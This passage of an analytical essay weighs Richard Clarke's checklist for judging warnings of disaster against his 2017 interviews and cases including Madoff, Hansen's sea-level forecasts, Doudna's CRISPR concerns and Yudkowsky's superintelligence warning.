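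In 2005, the examiners thought Markopolos was weak on expertise, data and motive, even though he was right. Clarke could fairly answer that they misjudged him, because Clarke asks for a credible refutation and theirs depended on trades that Madoff had made up. But the examiners didn't know the trades were fake, and people who have to judge a warning will often be in the same position.

### Picking winners in hindsight

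A reader named Ralph Gonzalez raised a more basic objection in a comment under Clarke's essay in The Penn Gazette. He wrote that he could start a blog for every major city in the world and forecast a severe economic downturn in each. He would be right about a few, and people should still ignore him. Many people issue warnings, and a book that starts from disasters will include the ones who turned out to be right.

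The Washington Times (2009) reported that the SEC's enforcement director told a hearing the agency received "hundreds of thousands of tips" a year and had fewer than 750 people to follow them up. That is more than one tip per person every working day, so the one from Markopolos is easier to single out now than it was then.

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event may indicate poor judgement. They draw on a formal model, two laboratory experiments and three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation published in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had big successes by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. A person who regularly makes extreme forecasts will predict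 more of the extreme events than a careful colleague, but will be wrong more often the rest of the time. Forecasting interest rates is very different from warning of a nuclear meltdown, and an engineer who gives one warning about one site is not a habitual forecaster. Still, the finding is a reason to ask about a person's failed predictions as well as the famous success.

McCluskey applied the checklist to Madoff and arrived at a somewhat low priority. He judged that ten of the 24 criteria supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear but probably did not. One of the eight was the criterion about first occurrences. Clarke told Harbinger that Madoff's fraud was an example of first occurrence syndrome, which is odd, since Ponzi schemes are named after a swindler of 1920. Perhaps he meant that nobody had seen one so large. McCluskey also started applying the checklist to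 other warnings, including al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water. He stopped when he found his answer to each would be "maybe".

Clarke's tests rule out Gonzalez's imaginary blogger, who has neither expertise nor data, but are less help in choosing among the thousands of competent people who have both. Clarke's account of the Iraq war includes a false alarm with respectable backing. Before speaking at the United Nations, Colin Powell went through the claims about Iraqi weapons line by line with a CIA analyst. He accepted one about biological weapons because it came from German intelligence, and did not ask how the Germans knew. Clarke's lesson is to ask one more question. This is sound advice, but the right question is much easier to identify afterwards.

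The data test is especially hard to apply to AI. MIT News reported that Clarke, speaking at MIT that autumn, again described Cassandras who hand their data to other experts and say "prove me wrong". Allen's critics could look at the same satellite photographs and dispute his reading of them. Nobody could examine a machine that did not exist and might be five or sixty years away, so the fact that nobody had proved Yudkowsky wrong meant much less.

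Clarke's advice to monitor and hedge is more defensible, because it doesn't depend on knowing who is right. It works best when there is an easy check. McCluskey points out that the SEC could have caught Madoff without following the mathematics, by noticing how many experts disbelieved him and asking them for simple ways to catch him in a lie. Clarke did not tell Harbinger what to check or watch for with AI.

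## AI beside the other warnings on radio, on television and at MIT

Clarke seems to have spent most of his other broadcast interviews in 2017 on Russia, terrorism and the climate, judging by their published descriptions. None of the descriptions mentions AI, but they are poor evidence of what he said. The Jordan Harbinger Show's summary of its interview doesn't mention AI either, even though the transcript shows that he brought it up.

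### Radio, podcasts and Bill Maher

The earliest of these conversations, Audioboom's *Episode 57* (2017), came out on May 5, before the book. It is about the "sentinel personality" and what it takes to tell the world that something terrible is coming. On publication day, May 23, Clarke spent 46 minutes on the radio programme On Point, which WBUR described as covering threats "from cyberattacks to climate change". On May 31 he was a guest for 22 minutes on BYUradio's *The Serious Risks of Ignoring Warnings and Leaking Intelligence* (2017). Its description focuses on American leaks of British intelligence after the Manchester bombing, and ISIS is the only topic from the book that it mentions.

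Amazon Music's *Richard Clarke* (2017) reissues the interview he gave the broadcaster Michael Smerconish on June 8. It comes closest to AI with a reference to "threatening technologies". MIT's announcement of a talk by Clarke that autumn uses the same phrase, so it probably comes from the book's publicity and is weak evidence of what the interview covered. The title of KQED's *Former Bush Adviser Richard Clarke Talks North Korea, Russia and Cybersecurity* covers most of the topics in its description. Trend Following Radio lists nine topics for its episode, from the Gulf War to global warming.

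WBUR and KQED posted audio without a transcript. Harvard Business Review's podcast has one, according to *When to Listen to a Dire Warning*, a notice from Clarke's firm, Good Harbor. The notice says he explains his method through "a few case studies" but doesn't name them.

Clarke appeared on the television show Real Time with Bill Maher at the end of June. Monsters and Critics' *Richard A. Clarke on Real Time* reports that he compared Russia's interference in the 2016 election to Russians landing on the Jersey Shore, and complained that the United States had done nothing to stop it happening again. The report mentions rising seas and cyber-warfare as subjects of the book. Trump was in his first months as president, and the producers seem to have wanted Clarke, a former White House security official, mainly to discuss the news.

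### The ranking question at MIT

Clarke had more room to choose his subject at MIT's Starr Forum on November 1. The Boston Calendar's *Starr Forum* (2017) listed the event as an hour and a half long, with a live stream on Facebook and a recording on YouTube. About 125 people came. After his talk, Clarke spoke with Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence, and took questions.

When someone asked Clarke to rank the threats, he stressed sea-level rise, according to MIT News. He said it could make some countries disappear, set off mass migrations and bring economic collapse in some areas. Kostich, who described the evening for the Boston Network for International Development, mentions Robert Ford's forecast of ISIS and the hope that better policy could prevent disasters. Neither account mentions AI. Both are short and leave out most of a 90-minute event, so Clarke may well have talked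 about Yudkowsky. But the MIT News reporter covered the ranking question and would probably have noted it if Clarke had put AI first.

His figures for sea-level rise were more dramatic than his earlier ones. In the summer he had told Harbinger that the UN's climate model allowed for about a metre of rise by 2100, whereas James Hansen thought six to nine metres more likely. A month before the MIT talk, *Is This ‘Cassandra’ Right About Climate Change?* (Eddy and Clarke, 2017) gave a slower version of Hansen's forecast. An older radio summary, *A Wake-Up Call for Slow Moving Disaster* (Olney, 2015), falls between the two.

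| Occasion | Mainstream or official figure | Hansen's forecast, or Clarke's version of it |
|---|---|---|
| Radio summary, August 2015 | None given | Ten feet (3 m) in 50 years |
| Clarke's podcast interview, summer 2017 | About 1 m by 2100 | 6–9 m, apparently by 2100 |
| Joint article, September 2017 | 2.0–2.7 m "physically plausible" this century | Possibly 1 m around mid-century, at least 5–9 m eventually |
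| Clarke at MIT, November 2017 | 3 m by 2100 | 6–9 m by 2050 or 2075 |

The official figure in the joint article comes from NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. Eddy and Clarke say it is more than double the UN climate panel's projection from four years earlier, which fits the one metre Clarke mentioned to Harbinger. The "consensus" of three metres reported from MIT is therefore far too high. Clarke or the reporter may have turned three feet into three metres.

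The more important change is that Clarke put a date on Hansen's forecast. At MIT he said the sea would rise five to nine metres within 33 to 58 years. Hansen gave no date, and said only that such a rise was nearly certain "eventually" if the world went on burning fossil fuels as before. Clarke made this mistake even though he had interviewed Hansen and written about him. He was more careful a year later, when he said that nobody knew exactly how fast or how far the sea would rise. He and Eddy reported Yudkowsky's dates more accurately, by quoting them.

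### Hansen and "melt Greenland"

Clarke defended Hansen by attacking scientific reticence. He told Harbinger that when he asked Hansen's critics what was wrong with the model, they said there might be nothing wrong with it, but Hansen had not followed the usual method of running a real-world experiment for others to repeat. Clarke took this back to Hansen, who answered, "Dick, what do you want me to do? Melt Greenland several times." Hansen could run simulations, and critics could always say that a simulation proves nothing, but by the time the real ice sheet showed whether he was right, it would be too late.

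This is the best argument in any of Clarke's interviews for acting before the proof is complete. It works because Hansen had more than the simulation to support him. Eddy and Clarke cite satellite measurements showing that Antarctica was losing 127 billion tons of ice a year and Greenland 286 billion. They also point to Hansen's record. Colleagues sharply criticized his climate warnings in the 1980s, and he defended them for more than a decade before temperatures confirmed them. His 2016 paper on sea level was also harshly received, but NOAA's new scenarios moved closer to his view.

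Clarke doesn't use the term "scientific reticence" consistently. Elsewhere in the Harbinger interview, he uses it to mean an official's trick of ordering another study to look busy. Garber reverses the meaning, listing it as a trait of the person giving the warning, who rushes ahead without complete data or proper protocols. That definition would make the missing experiments a mark against Hansen, whereas Clarke holds them against the critics.

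Hansen also went beyond his field when Eddy and Clarke asked him whether the loss of the coastal cities would mean economic collapse and "a new dark ages". "Yeah," he said, and added that the world could become practically ungovernable. In his review for Bayesian Investor, McCluskey was persuaded that at least one competent expert thinks the UN panel underestimates the risk. But he saw little expertise, and no sign of data, in Hansen's comments on how society would cope.

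### Doudna and Morrison

Clarke discussed Jennifer Doudna's warning most fully. In the Big Think video, he applies the checklist to her one question at a time, leaving out only the part about critics. He says she is an expert because she created the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, and that she has "a wealth of data" on what it can do. The misuse she fears has never happened before, and it sounds like Hollywood fiction. It is also unclear who should decide which kinds of gene editing to allow, or who would enforce the decision across borders.

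Clarke calls her an unusual Cassandra because she invented the thing she worries about, while most of the others observe or study theirs. She told him and Eddy that she was afraid she had become Dr. Frankenstein. The scenarios in the video include biological weapons, North Korean or Chinese super-soldiers, and a caste society in which some people are bred for menial work and others to rule. Clarke introduces the soldiers as something "we discussed with her", so the idea may have come from him and Eddy, both former security officials.

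Doudna's data show what the tool can do to a genome, but not that any government would breed an army. McCluskey, who disclosed that he owned shares in CRISPR companies, thought she understood her technology better than anyone in the book's other scenarios understood theirs, but the warnings still sounded to him like Hollywood fantasy. He wrote that there was little dispute about what gene editing could do and "plenty of confusion about what people want".

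Clarke was less careful with David Morrison's warning about asteroids. He wrongly included asteroids among dangers that had occurred only in films. They have hit the Earth many times and left craters to study, so Morrison has the easiest answer of the four to anyone who laughs at his warning. People disagree about how often large impacts happen and how much it is worth spending to prevent one.

Clarke turns to Yudkowsky next in the same video, and could easily have asked the same questions about him as about Doudna. Yudkowsky does as well as Doudna on three of them, since nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, the idea sounds like a film, and no official is in charge of preventing it. His expertise and data are harder to establish, and on these points Clarke tells viewers about the famous people who share the worry. Perhaps Clarke went through the whole list and the editors cut it.

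### Yudkowsky on Clarke's own tests

Clarke gave the briefest version of his tests a year later, in an interview with a Michigan newspaper, the Northern Express (Miller, 2018, *National Security Expert Richard A. Clarke Weighs In*). They were much the same as those he gave Harbinger: expertise, data and scrutiny by other experts. He now specified that the expertise must have been recognised before the prediction and that the results must be transparent. The Harbinger version also covered a person's record and motives.

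Yudkowsky's claim to expertise in 2017 was mixed. Clarke and Eddy call him well known in academic circles and in Silicon Valley, and he had made the subject his life's work. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom they quote, took superintelligence just as seriously. But they say Yudkowsky was known for coining "friendly AI", and coining a term does not show expertise in the problem it names. He was also self-taught and worked outside the universities, while the people who give warnings in the book are, as Garber observes, generally scientists at prestigious institutions. In his defence, few AI researchers at the time worked on controlling a machine smarter than its makers, and an expert in image recognition might have given the question little thought.

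Yudkowsky did much worse on data. The GeekWire article reports no measurement or experiment of his, only an argument that humans dominate the planet because they are the smartest species on it, so if they stop being the smartest they will survive only at the whim of whatever is. Someone can assess that argument without data, by asking whether intelligence brings that kind of power, or whether a machine would want anything that conflicts with human survival. But Clarke's procedure of having experts repeat the work and collect more data can't be applied to it. Yudkowsky could give Hansen's reply, since nobody can build a superintelligence several times to see what happens, but Hansen could also point to the missing ice. If that reply were enough by itself, it would excuse the lack of data behind every forecast of a disaster that nobody can test in advance.

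Neither the video nor the GeekWire article describes any earlier forecast by Yudkowsky, right or wrong. That is a real gap, given how much Clarke makes of Hansen's record. Yudkowsky's main forecast has no date, and he insisted that nobody could supply one. This may have been the honest answer, but it also left no deadline by which he could be proved wrong. He did tell Clarke and Eddy that once an AI begins to look as if it might be smarter than people, "the stuff that is way smarter than you is not very far away". That prediction can be tested, but by his account the result would come when there was little time left to act on it.

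Clarke's test of showing the work to other experts varies between interviews. He told Miller that asking whether other experts have found a mistake "clears out 90 percent of the Chicken Littles". Taken literally, this would have ruled out Hansen, whose 2016 paper some scientists criticised harshly. Later in the same interview, Clarke says that an outlier isn't necessarily wrong, and that people should test the opinion and see whether the consensus moves towards it. He had told Harbinger that the critics must fault the data credibly. This rule is more sensible, but applying it to Yudkowsky requires knowing what his critics said, and the GeekWire article quotes none of them. It names Hawking, Gates, Musk and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos on the worried side. The book's claim that nearly all the experts expected an intelligence explosion doesn't help either. McCluskey says the claim is wrong,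 and even if it were right, it would make Yudkowsky an outlier only in what he thought would happen afterwards.

His motives are a slight reason to doubt him, since he had co-founded a nonprofit that worked on the remedy he recommended. But he also told people that he expected the work to fail, which was unlikely to help him raise money.

The podcast in early May was about one more trait Clarke has in mind, "sentinel intelligence". An Israeli psychiatrist told him that people with it are highly anxious but still function well. In a restaurant, such a person smells the smoke first and pulls the fire alarm without waiting to see what the other diners do. No such person is in the smoke-filled room in Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms, and Yudkowsky seems to have seen himself in that role. He told Clarke and Eddy that this was "the hour before the final exam". But anxious people also see danger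 where there is none. McCluskey asked, reasonably, where he would get decent evidence about the anxiety of someone he had never met.

With so little data, Yudkowsky would have ranked below Hansen and Doudna in 2017 on any fair reading of these tests. The tests don't include the support of Gates, Musk and Hawking, which persuaded Clarke to look into the subject.

### Hostile states and the later interviews

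Garber complained mainly that the book gives no guide to ranking threats like these against hostile states. He found this surprising in two men who had worked on the National Security Council. China, Iran, North Korea and Russia already took up most of senior officials' time, he wrote, and left little for pandemics and rising seas, let alone asteroids or new technology. Officials also have to divide a limited budget, which they do according to who has power and what incentives they face. They can't use a checklist for examining one warning at a time to decide how much money to move from Russia to AI.

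Clarke promoted his book about neglected dangers on Maher's programme and KQED, where the advertised subjects were Russia and North Korea. In an answer at MIT, he ranked the book's threats only against one another.

Garber adds that many of the new threats are dangerous and could also become weapons for America's adversaries. The super-soldiers in the Doudna interview are an example, and AI is an obvious candidate. He thinks the book says too little about global governance and the norms that countries might need for AI and gene editing in war. Clarke goes a little further in the Big Think video by mentioning a treaty to limit AI, but he doesn't say how it would deal with a rival that saw AI as a military advantage.

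AI does not seem to have risen in Clarke's ranking afterwards. In November 2018 Miller asked which inadequately addressed global threat worried him most, and he again said sea-level rise. He expected it to destroy major cities, including Miami and parts of New York and Boston, within the lifetime of that year's high school students. The interview's only mention of AI is Clarke's suggestion that demographic experts and AI programs could draw fairer electoral districts than politicians do. Garber was similarly hopeful. He found the book's faith in human Cassandras "quaint" and looked forward to "Cassandra machines" that would warn of failing infrastructure, natural disasters and epidemics.

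Clarke was later a guest on KCRW's *Artificial Intelligence and your life in the future*, a radio programme about the dangers of AI. The other guest was Amy Webb, whose book *The Big Nine* warns that the large technology companies and their "thinking machines" could erode humanity. According to the programme's description, Webb gives the warning about AI, and Clarke "adds perspective on America's lack of long-range planning".
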